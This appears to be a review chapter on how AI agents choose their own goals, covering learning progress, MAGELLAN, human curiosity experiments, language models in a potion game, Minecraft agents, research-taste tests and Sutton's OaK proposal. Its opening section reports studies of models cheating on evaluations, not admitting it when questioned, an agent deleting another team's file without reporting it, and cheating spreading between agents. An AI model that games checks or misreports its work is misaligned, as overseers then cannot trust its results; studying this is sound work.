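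Cheating is common in current models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it in every one of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8% (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). The models often failed to admit it when testers questioned them afterwards. The evaluation group METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks, a figure quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

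The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched publicly on 1 December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 figures below are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

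| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which describes this case, also notes that the estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's true cheating rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.2% and 7.8%, so small differences in the table mean little. But the difference between 1% and 60% is large enough to suggest that frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of training on tasks with checkers, although the tracker tests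 finished models and can't show which part of their training made the difference.

A low average rate of cheating may not hold when many agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. Cheating also carried over to a new problem, where 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record.

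These results are a particular problem for automatic generators, because a person who writes a task by hand can look at a few solutions and notice a problem. Endless Terminals keeps a task if o3 passes its tests at least once in 16 attempts, and a pass that exploits a badly written test counts as much as a real solution. The filter can therefore keep a task that is impossible as described but easy to cheat on, and a model that trains on it can earn the reward only by cheating.

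## How an agent can choose its next goal: learning progress and language-model judgement

An agent with a supply of tasks and sound checkers for them still needs a way to choose which task to practise next. Some methods choose based on the agent's record of successes and failures. Others, such as OMNI, consult a language model.

### Four rules applied to four goals

Suppose a household robot has four goals. It can stack two blocks nearly every time. It is getting better at pouring water into a glass. It will never be strong enough to lift the piano. Its fourth goal is to get heads when it tosses a coin, which happens half the time however much it practises.

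- **Uniform choice** gives every goal the same chance, so half of the robot's practice goes to the piano and the coin.
- **Novelty** favours whatever the robot has achieved least often, much as Skew-Fit favoured rare camera images. This draws the robot towards unfamiliar outcomes, but the piano never leaves the floor, so it stays at the top of the list forever.
- **Intermediate difficulty** favours goals at which the robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. XLand's task filter and Absolute Zero's reward for its proposer are both versions of this rule. A simple score is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate.
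- **Learning progress** favours goals at which the success rate is changing.

Akakzia and colleagues combined the last idea with the success rate in 2021:

value = (1 − success rate) × learning progress

The first factor lowers the value of goals that the robot has nearly mastered. If the robot picks goals in proportion to their scores, it divides its practice like this:

| Goal | Success rate | Learning progress | Value | Share of practice by difficulty | Share of practice by value |
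|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 15% | 3% |
| Pour water | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 42% | 97% |
| Lift the piano | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Toss heads | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 42% | 0% |

The difficulty rule can't distinguish pouring from tossing a coin, because the robot succeeds at each half the time. Under this rule, the robot would keep choosing the coin toss for as long as it ran. Learning progress distinguishes the two because only the success rate for pouring is changing.

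However, the robot has to estimate that movement from a limited number of attempts. If it compares its last ten coin tosses with the ten before, the two success rates will differ by about 0.18 on average, just by chance. The coin then gets a value of about 0.09, more than half that of pouring water. With 100 tosses in each batch, the average gap shrinks to about 0.06, but the robot has to toss the coin 200 times.

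A robot can also get worse at a task. If its success rate at pouring falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while it practises other things, its learning progress is −0.3. The formula then gives pouring a negative value, so the robot would avoid it just when it needs more practice. Many systems therefore use the absolute value of learning progress, which gives pouring a value of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) recommends the same correction to psychologists who model human curiosity.

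Finally, the rule should favour goals on which the robot would improve most with more practice, but the robot can measure only how much it has improved so far. A goal that it has never tried, or one that will become possible only after it learns something else, shows no progress. Systems that use learning progress therefore still pick some goals at random.

### MAGELLAN: predicting progress on thousands of goals

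A robot with four goals can keep a record of how well it does on each, but with tens of thousands of goals it would try most of them too rarely to notice any change. Before 2025, researchers had three ways around this, each with a drawback. An agent can stop regularly and test itself on every goal, which takes a huge number of attempts. It can update a goal's record only when it practises that goal, but then it misses improvements that carry over from practising similar goals. Or an expert can sort the goals into groups and have the agent keep one record per group, but how well this works depends on how good the grouping is.

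The method in *MAGELLAN* has a language model predict the agent's success instead. The model reads a goal g and returns C(g), an estimated probability of success. It learns from the outcomes of recent attempts, and the system also keeps earlier versions of it. Learning progress is the difference between the current and an earlier prediction, without its sign:

progress(g) = | C_now(g) − C_earlier(g) |

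If the earlier version gave a goal a 20% chance of success and the current one gives it 50%, its progress is 0.3. Because the model places goals with similar meanings close together, practice on one goal also changes the predictions for similar goals. The agent starts by choosing all its goals at random. It gradually reduces the random share to 20% and chooses the rest in proportion to their predicted progress.

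The researchers tested this in Little-Zoo, a text version of the Playground world in which IMAGINE learned. A goal in Little-Zoo combines an instruction with a set of objects in the scene. Plants need water, herbivores need plants and carnivores need herbivores, so to grow a lion, an agent must first grow a plant and then use it to grow a herbivore. If the scene has no water, the goal is impossible, but the agent isn't told this. Of the roughly 20 million combinations, 80% are impossible, 16% involve only grasping something and 0.1% involve growing a carnivore.

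In the main experiment, a small language-model agent trained for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals sampled in these proportions. Only 25 of the goals were about carnivores, so an agent that chose goals uniformly would try one about once in a thousand episodes. Among the methods that needed no expert help, only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category.

One competing method learned faster than MAGELLAN. It kept tallies for groups of goals that the researchers had defined, one of which contained all the impossible goals. The method needed very little practice to set that group aside, whereas MAGELLAN had to discover which 20,000 goals were impossible. The researchers note that the group-based method would fail completely if the impossible goals were mixed in with the others, so its advantage depends on knowledge that nobody would have in an unfamiliar goal space.

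MAGELLAN's predictions also carried over to goals that the agent had never practised. They were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method that tracks each goal separately and 0.09 for the one that uses the expert's groups. MAGELLAN's error ranged from 0.01 for grasping to 0.30 for carnivores, the category where good guidance would help most.

In another test, the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training. If the agent was in the middle of learning about carnivores, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, and the agent kept learning about as well as it did with the expert's groups. If the agent wasn't making progress on any goals when they were replaced, MAGELLAN had no progress to extend to the new ones, and the expert's groups led to new progress sooner.

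The experiment used a small model in a small, tidy world, and the designers supplied every goal. Like PowerPlay, the method has no information about which goals people care about.

### Do people follow learning progress?

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave 382 people a game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player saw a member of one family and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, a single visible feature determined the answer. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and the third required the player to combine two features. In the fourth, the answers were random. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players chose which family to play on each of 250 further turns.

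The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families and warned them of a test. These players spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. The other 186 players had no such instruction and spent 33% of their turns on the easiest family. Even so, 52 of these 186 mastered all three learnable families.

To find out what drove these choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family i a utility at each turn t:

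U(i, t) = w_PC × PC(i, t) + w_LP × LP(i, t)

PC is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 attempts, and LP is the change between the earlier and later part of those attempts. The weights describe the player's preferences. For example, a negative w_PC means that the player seeks out families they often get wrong. This model described the choices of more than 70% of players better than models with only one of the two terms or a model of random choice.

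The two terms seem to have different effects. Players who mainly sought out errors often ended up stuck on the random family, and 35% of them mastered all three learnable ones, compared with 64% of players who mainly followed progress. This doesn't prove that following progress caused the better results, since someone who learns the third family quickly will also see more progress there.

The average weight on learning progress was only slightly above zero and varied widely between players, so many must have ignored progress or even avoided it. The study still shows that people notice how fast they are improving and that this affects what many of them do next.

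Other experiments had similar results. Poli, Meyer and colleagues found in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* that people tended to stay with a sequence of events while they were learning from it, then moved to one where they expected to learn more. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) report that 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game of hide and seek preferred characters that were new to them and offered more learning progress. In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the handful of activities on offer, so the results show more about how people divide their time than about where their goals come from.

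### People and language models choose among six potions

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use a language model as a stand-in for human interest, which assumes that the model's preferences resemble people's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this assumption by comparing five language models with 175 people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment.

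The player is an alchemist's apprentice, and each goal is to brew one of six potions. Four of them take two ingredients and the other two take four, always in a particular order that the player has to discover. Some recipes use other potions as ingredients, and knowing one recipe can help with another. After each attempt, the flask either fills or stays empty. The game has three phases:

1. **Practice.** The player attempts each potion twice, in an order set by the game.
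2. **Free choice.** For 144 turns, the player decides which potion to attempt.
3. **Surprise test.** The player attempts each of the six potions four times without feedback, along with two new ones whose recipes follow from the others.

Nobody told the players about the test or paid them for learning recipes. A player with four ingredients has 12 ordered ways to use two of them and 24 ways to use all four. A player who tried every option would find all six recipes in at most 4 × 12 + 2 × 24 = 96 attempts, well within the 144 available.

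The surprise test is important because success during free choice can mislead. Someone who finds one recipe and repeats it will fill nearly every flask and learn nothing else. Molinaro and colleagues also measured how varied the choices were, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of turns spent on potion i. The result is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion, 0.69 for one who splits the turns equally between two, and 1.79, the maximum, for one who splits them equally among all six.

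Each model played 50 times in a text version of the game, with its full history in view. Centaur is a model that its developers trained on data from psychology experiments so that it would imitate people. These are the averages:

| Player | Correct in free choice | Correct in surprise test (six potions) | Same potion as the turn before | Entropy of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
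| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |

GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and repeated it. In at least half of its runs, it chose the same potion on all 144 turns. Its test score of 22% is close to the 17% a player would get by knowing only one of the six recipes. Under the learning-progress rule, a potion loses its value once the player can brew it reliably, so GPT-5 did roughly the opposite of following the rule.

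Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but less successful. In every run it chose the first potion on the list most often, and in at least half of the runs it never brewed a potion correctly during free choice.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people. It divided its turns among the potions and learned nearly all the recipes, although its runs varied less than people's did. Many people worked through the possible recipes in the order the ingredients appeared, and no model did this to the same extent.

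Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition of a known recipe as reward hacking. The label is debatable, because the instructions explained how to fill a flask but did not require the player to learn all six recipes. A player who wants full flasks has no reason to stop using a recipe that works. But most people explored anyway after receiving similar instructions, so the difference in behaviour is real even if the label is wrong.

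### Attempts to make the models more human

The researchers tried several changes to see whether the gap would close. In one, they let three of the models reason step by step before each choice. Gemini then scored 100% on the test but switched potions more often than people do. Qwen's choices became more varied, with an entropy of 0.73, and its test score doubled to 38%. GPT-5's test score rose from 22% to 32%, but its choices became even less varied.

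Another prompt described the models as university students taking part in a study for course credit. GPT-5 and Qwen hardly changed their behaviour. Gemini began to rotate through all six potions in a fixed order, perhaps exaggerating how a diligent student would behave. It completed about ten cycles per run, compared with two for people.

Changing the story had little effect on most models. When the potions became acrobatic moves, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success during free choice rose from 7% to 45%, but it still kept to almost the same goal throughout.

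People had played on a screen, so the text version might have put the models at a disadvantage. The researchers tested this by having a newer model, GPT-5.4, play the original game in a web browser. It chose the same potion as the turn before 84% of the time and scored 18% on the test. GPT-5 had repeated recipes that worked, but GPT-5.4 often repeated ingredients whether they worked or not. Operating a browser may have caused some of this, but the text-only format can't fully explain the gap between people and models.

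Results were more mixed in a second game, where players filled nets with one of three sea creatures and lost their catch so far if they switched to another. People tend to stay with a creature after switching has become the better choice. Gemini and Qwen had a similar bias, and GPT-5 had a stronger one. Centaur switched too readily, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never switched in 30 of its 40 runs. The human data for this game were public, so Gemini may have been trained on them.

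### What six options can show

Because the game had only six goals, Molinaro and colleagues could measure exactly how players divided their turns among them and what they learned. The list of goals was visible to the models, so the researchers could also rule out that a model neglected some goals because it hadn't thought of them. The game is therefore a fair test of whether a model keeps trying new things on its own.

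The potion experiment is evidence against handing a model a list of goals and expecting its choices to be as varied as those of a group of people. It doesn't test whether a model can recognise a worthwhile goal. The six potions have no use outside the game, none matters more than another, and players can't invent a seventh. In OMNI, the model instead judges what people would find interesting, and a model that repeats one potion when it plays might still judge that well.

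The newest model in the study is also GPT-5.4, with no results for later systems such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Even among these older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro explored widely, so repetition isn't a fixed property of language models.

### Setting a new goal every day in Minecraft

Minecraft offers far more than six goals. Players can gather materials, make tools, build shelters and explore for as long as they like. Voyager, an early language-model agent for the game, had a separate curriculum module that proposed each task, because its designers expected an agent to struggle with a vague instruction to explore. Voyager stored the code for each task it learned as a reusable skill.

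*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate module and lets the acting agent choose its own goals. Each morning in the game, the agent, a language model, uses its situation and what it has learned so far to set a goal for the day and plan the steps. It carries out the steps by writing short programs. At dawn, the game pauses while the agent reviews the past day. It keeps private notes about its own places and possessions, but shares general lessons and working programs with two other agents, each in its own copy of the world. The language model gets no further training, so everything the agents learn is in these notes and programs.

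The researchers ran the system ten times, each for 30 game days with three agents. They compared it with their own versions of Voyager and Echo, another Minecraft agent, and with a "planner-only" version that had no lasting memory. The hardest achievement was reaching the Nether, a dangerous region that players enter through a portal made of obsidian, a very hard rock.

| Method | Deaths per agent | Made diamond tools | Obtained obsidian | Entered the Nether |
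|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenKAGE | 16.2 | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Planner-only | 27.9 | 16 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo | 73.6 | 26 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Voyager | 228.9 | 1 of 30 | 0 | 0 |

These results show that an agent can make a lot of progress in Minecraft without assigned tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it chose its goals well. The planner-only version also ran without assigned tasks, so its poorer results reflect the missing memory. Voyager had a separate module for choosing tasks, but it differed from OpenKAGE in so many other ways that comparing the two can't isolate the module's effect.

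A further test suggests that choosing the goal wasn't the main difficulty. When agents shared their lessons word for word instead of merging them into general rules, 14 of the 30 made a diamond pickaxe. Eight of those 14 then set themselves the goal of getting obsidian, but none succeeded because they kept dying or running out of time before they had the equipment.

That is perhaps unsurprising, since people have written a great deal about how to progress in Minecraft, and a language model will have been trained on much of it. A model's choice of next goal is likely to be less dependable in a world without such guides. Yuan and colleagues use "open-ended" to mean only that there is no fixed end point. They didn't test whether the agents kept choosing new goals, and all the main runs took place in the same generated world.

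### Judging which research is worth doing

Choosing the next goal is harder in research because nobody has written a guide to what comes next. Researchers call the ability to pick good problems and approaches "taste". Several tests in 2026 measured taste in language models, and the results depend heavily on which part of the job each test covers.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final set has 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researcher was strongly confident.

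The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference on an estimated 77%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both strong on other tests, scored close to 50%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between the models and the researchers is less likely to be due to chance.

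Researchers' preferences are a less firm standard than the answer to a mathematics problem. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and agreement reached 77% after Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest cases. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that neither they nor the models had put in enough effort to reach a considered opinion. Models might also have good reasons to disagree with researchers, but the test cannot show this because nobody carried out the proposals.

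*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids that problem by fixing the research question and measuring results. On each of eight machine-learning problems, the model chooses an experiment, reads the result and chooses the next, while a separate program writes the code. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2.

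Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A model can therefore be better than an expert at choosing the next step when the goal is fixed and feedback is quick. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems of that kind, and they note that this could make progress look faster than it is elsewhere.

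A third test, *IdeaTaste* (2026), gave models more freedom. It had six models read research papers published up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals in total, then compared these with papers that people published in the same fields in 2026. The models chose similar problems and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that people pursued.

Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing their origin gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, and did not see them as opportunities that people had missed. The experts were judging how likely an idea is to succeed, so a few of those ideas could still turn out well.

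In the autonomous research that Anthropic describes, the models don't have to choose their next goal. Its automated alignment researchers, built on Claude Opus 4.8, each work on one known failure at a time. An agent searches the literature, proposes a method, trains the target model for about 30 minutes and tries to raise its score on safety benchmarks over many rounds. The agent picks the method but is given the problem and the measure of success. Anthropic considers this comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark decides whether a fix works, so the result doesn't depend on a person's flawed judgement. This arrangement excludes research questions that nobody yet knows how to score.

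## OaK: one lifelong reward and sub-tasks the agent makes itself

Every rule for choosing goals needs a set of goals to choose from. Richard Sutton thinks nobody has to design that set. In his proposal, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), an agent keeps one reward function for life and makes up smaller tasks of its own from what it comes across. He set out the idea in a 2025 talk, which Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises. (Amii is a Canadian AI research institute.)

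In an MIT lecture described in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton illustrated self-made sub-tasks with a video of a baby moving from one toy to the next. He put the baby's problems into words, such as how to get a toy to make its sound again. He argued that people have to create such problems for themselves because nobody could build them all in beforehand.

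Sigaud and colleagues expected an agent with a single reward function to settle into an optimum and stop changing. Sutton answers with the "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. An agent can therefore never work out the best policy and has to keep adjusting to whichever part of the world it is in. The grid agent could finish learning because its world had only 100 cells. Sutton's answer is a good one, and Zhu and Van Roy's bandit also shows that learning under a fixed reward need not end. But although a big world guarantees that there is more to learn, an agent could still get stuck on a poor policy and learn none of it.

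### How the agent makes its own tasks

Amii lists five steps, which an OaK agent would repeat throughout its life. A sixth decides what to keep.

1. **Form a feature.** A feature is a number that the agent computes from its experience. One might be high whenever the baby has a rattle in its hand.
2. **Set a sub-task.** The agent tries to reach a state in which the feature is high.
3. **Learn an option.** An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as reaching for the rattle until it is in hand.
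4. **Learn a model of the option.** The model predicts where the option will lead and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. **Plan.** The agent uses its models to compare sequences of options, without working through every muscle movement.
6. **Keep what helps.** Features and options that improve the agent's plans stay, and the others make room for new ones.

New features can build on old ones, so later sub-tasks can be more abstract. A sub-task is a goal in the sense used here, because it has a description (the feature) and a reward function. The agent supplies both, and the designer supplies only the lifelong reward.

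### Sub-tasks that respect the reward

In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) proposed keeping the ordinary reward in a sub-task and adding a bonus at the end. The simplest reward function would reward the agent for reaching the feature as fast as possible, but the fastest way may be a bad one.

Suppose the agent describes each state s by features x₁(s), x₂(s) and so on. It estimates the state's value v(s), the discounted reward it expects from there on, by giving each feature a weight:

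v(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

For sub-task i, the agent replaces the weight wᵢ with a "bonus weight" w̄ᵢ, one of the highest values that wᵢ takes over time. Stopping in state s is then worth

zᵢ(s) = v(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) · xᵢ(s)

and the agent looks for the option with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹r_K + γᴷ⁻¹zᵢ(s_K)

where K is the step at which it stops. The rewards r₁ to r_K are the ordinary ones, so anything the agent loses on the way counts against the option.

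The bonus makes sense because a feature's importance can change. Having an umbrella is more valuable on a wet day than on a dry one, so it helps to know how to fetch one before it rains. If a feature's weight never changes, the agent can learn that weight once and doesn't need the sub-task.

For example, a delivery robot has a feature that is 1 at the lift and 0 elsewhere, and it gets a bonus of 5 for stopping there. The short path crosses a muddy yard and gives a total reward of −8, while a detour along the corridor gives −2. The robot's current value estimates are all zero, and we leave out discounting for now.

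| Route | Reward on the way | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | −8 | 5 | −3 |
| Detour | −2 | 5 | 3 |

A robot told only to reach the lift quickly would cross the yard, but the reward-respecting robot takes the corridor. If the corridor were locked, this robot would do best to stay where it is, since stopping there is worth 0 and crossing the yard is worth −3.

With discounting, the size of the bonus can change which route the robot takes. If the detour takes eight steps longer and γ is 0.99, the delay reduces the value of the bonus by about 8%. That is a loss of 0.4 points for a bonus of 5, but more than 7 for a bonus of 100. The detour saves only 6 points, so with the larger bonus the robot crosses the yard.

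Sutton and colleagues found the same effect in a 72-cell grid with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal in the second room and lost 1 point for each step in a patch of cells on the direct path to the doorway. The option for reaching the doorway led the agent around the patch when the bonus weight was 1, and straight through it when the weight was 100.

The researchers then let the agent plan with a model of each option. Planning with the reward-respecting option was much faster than planning with single moves alone. An option that took the shortest path to the doorway made planning slower than having no option, perhaps because it was rarely part of a good route. All the agents eventually found the best route.

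A second test used four rooms, four doorways and moves that went in the intended direction only two thirds of the time. Reward-respecting options again gave the fastest planning, ahead of shortest-path options and two established methods for discovering options. The slowest method, option-critic, also learns from the ordinary reward but adds no bonus for stopping. It rarely produced four distinct, useful options, partly because it learned little about states it seldom visited. Planning with single moves was slower than planning with reward-respecting options but ended up slightly ahead of every method on the researchers' measure, though they doubt this final difference is meaningful.

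These experiments are good evidence for one part of the cycle, but the agent didn't form its own features. The researchers gave each cell its own feature and chose the doorways as the cells worth reaching. They describe sub-tasks based on features as perhaps their newest and least proven idea, and it doesn't specify which features an agent should pursue.

### Where the one reward comes from

OaK doesn't say what the lifelong reward should be. For animals, the obvious source is evolution. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. Take an agent, a set of possible reward functions, a range of environments and a measure of fitness, F, which scores the agent's whole life history h. The optimal reward function is

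r* = the r that gives the highest average F(h) over the environments

The agent never sees F. It learns from r during its life, and r is good if agents that learn from it end up fit.

The researchers tried this in a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one environment to the next. Fitness went up by 1 for every step on which the agent was not hungry, and drinking added nothing. However, a thirsty agent couldn't eat. A computer tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and this one was best:

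| State | Fitness per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry or thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

(The odd preference for thirst in the last two rows matters little, because the agent is hungry nearly all the time.)

The best reward function penalised thirst, as did every other one that beat the best reward function based on fitness alone, although fitness doesn't depend directly on thirst. This is probably because an agent rewarded only for food has to find water, drink, walk to the food and eat before it learns that any of these steps was useful. With a thirst penalty, it learns sooner. The penalty has to be about the right size, since some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents had low fitness.

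In Singh and colleagues' account, what stays the same across environments (thirst prevents eating) goes into the reward, and the agent learns only what varies, such as where the water is. An OaK agent could instead discover for itself that being free of thirst sometimes matters, and make drinking a sub-task.

The same disagreement arises over play. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, argue that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort. If this is right, the baby's reward already favours playing with rattles, so the baby isn't only working out sub-tasks for some simpler reward.

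In this account, the designer sets up a search for the reward instead of writing the reward directly. Singh and colleagues chose the fitness measure, the environments and the two features, hunger and thirst, that a reward could depend on. The search then selected a reward within those limits.

### Rewards that change over generations

A simulation doesn't need an explicit fitness measure if its creatures live, breed and die. What evolves then depends on the simulated environment. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth* (2024), for example, too much food stopped the rewards from evolving, and scarcer food led to smaller rewards for movement.

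Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, studied creatures called Ents, which eat plants, mate and live for at most about 200 seconds. An Ent's reward has seven terms, each with its own coefficient. The terms cover food, offspring, pain and four kinds of thing that Ents can gain or give away, including coins. All the Ents share one policy, which keeps learning.

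The coefficients change at each birth. For every term except pain, the mother compares the reward she has collected with an inherited expectation for her age. If she has collected more, her child inherits a slightly higher coefficient and a higher expectation. If she has collected less, both go down. For example, if a mother expected 6 points from coins and got 9, her child values coins slightly more than she did.

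This rule alone doesn't distinguish useful coins from useless ones. But Ents that spend their time on coins eat less and have fewer children, so their tastes spread less. Bailey tested this by starting with a fairly high coefficient for useless coins and then adding more and more of them to the world. In other runs, coins acted as vitamins or poisons that changed an Ent's energy and its chance of breeding.

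| Condition | Populations that survived | Coin coefficient at the end (0.3 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Useless coins, fixed rewards | 0 of 20 | 0.3 |
| Useless coins, changing rewards | 18 of 22 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Vitamins, changing rewards | 12 of 12 | 1.0, the maximum |
| Weaker poison, slow increase | 9 of 12 | 0.01 |
| Stronger poison, fast increase | 0 of 12 | none survived |

With fixed rewards, learning delayed the collapse but never prevented it, because the Ents only got better at pursuing a harmful goal. Changing the rewards saved most populations, unless the harm grew too fast. Letting the Ents' bodies evolve as well didn't always help, and all 12 populations that did this died out when useless coins increased quickly.

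Bailey's claim that the Ents adapt without explicit encouragement to survive is slightly overstated, because the pain term penalises an early death. But the populations with fixed rewards had the same penalty, so it can't explain why the others did better.

Bailey still chose the seven terms of the reward function, found workable starting values by trial and error, and fixed the coefficient for pain. The rewards could change only through the other six coefficients, which were bounded. In a further experiment, the coin coefficient started near zero and rose to its maximum when vitamins appeared, but the reward function had included a term for coins from the start. If shelters had appeared instead, no term could have rewarded an Ent for using one. Bailey suggests letting the reward function add new terms but leaves open how to do it.

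### What exists and what is still a plan

Researchers have shown that agents can learn options, model them and plan with them in small worlds, but nobody has yet built the whole of OaK at scale. According to The Tech, Sutton said in his MIT lecture that he couldn't show large examples, mainly because continual learning in neural networks is still unreliable. The networks lose old knowledge as they learn new things, and after long training they can lose the ability to learn at all.

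He thinks both problems can be solved. One method gives each weight in the network its own learned step size, which sets how much the weight changes after each example, so that weights holding old knowledge barely change. Another, called continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights during training.

Even with reliable learning, the parts would have to work together. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that having a collection of options doesn't show that an agent can organise them, plan with them, or interrupt one plan and resume it later. Some newer systems integrate some of the parts with outside help. The agent in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) learns options and an abstract model together, but its main goal comes from outside, and a language model proposes the sub-goals.

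*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. They want to build agents that learn from experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying data. Their long-term target is a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed concedes that this is impossible with current hardware, since memory alone would probably use more than 20 watts. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years.

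### The case against synthetic data

In the same interview, Sutton calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake", directly challenging the automatic task generators that many developers now use. He and Javed give two reasons.

First, a program that generates data describes a small world, so it will leave out things that matter, such as the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking. Second, somebody has to decide which data are good. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. To generate useful data for it, a company would first have to hire experts who understood the problem. The drone could instead learn from its own flights, without those experts.

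The second reason is too strong as a general claim. Absolute Zero needed no expert to judge its puzzles because Python could check them, but no comparable checker exists for echoes. Sutton treats games and mathematics as special cases where the rules are already known.

The interviewers raised a harder case, self-driving cars, which some companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting those simulators whenever they fail to match the road. He would rather have the agent learn its own model of the world, which it could correct from experience. That would remove a bottleneck, but he doesn't discuss an advantage of simulators, which is that a simulated drone can crash ten thousand times at almost no expense. The published tests of reward-respecting sub-tasks took place in worlds far smaller than any driving simulator.

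### Would the agent's pursuits look like ours?

OaK explains well how a single lifelong reward can lead an agent to pursue many different things. But a sub-task is useful only if its feature sometimes affects that reward, which implies that the agent has no reason to pursue anything that never does.

An office robot rewarded only for keeping its battery charged might learn to find sockets, open doors and avoid people who unplug things. It would have no reason to learn the piano. In a house where people plugged it in after every tune, though, the same reward might lead it to practise for hours.

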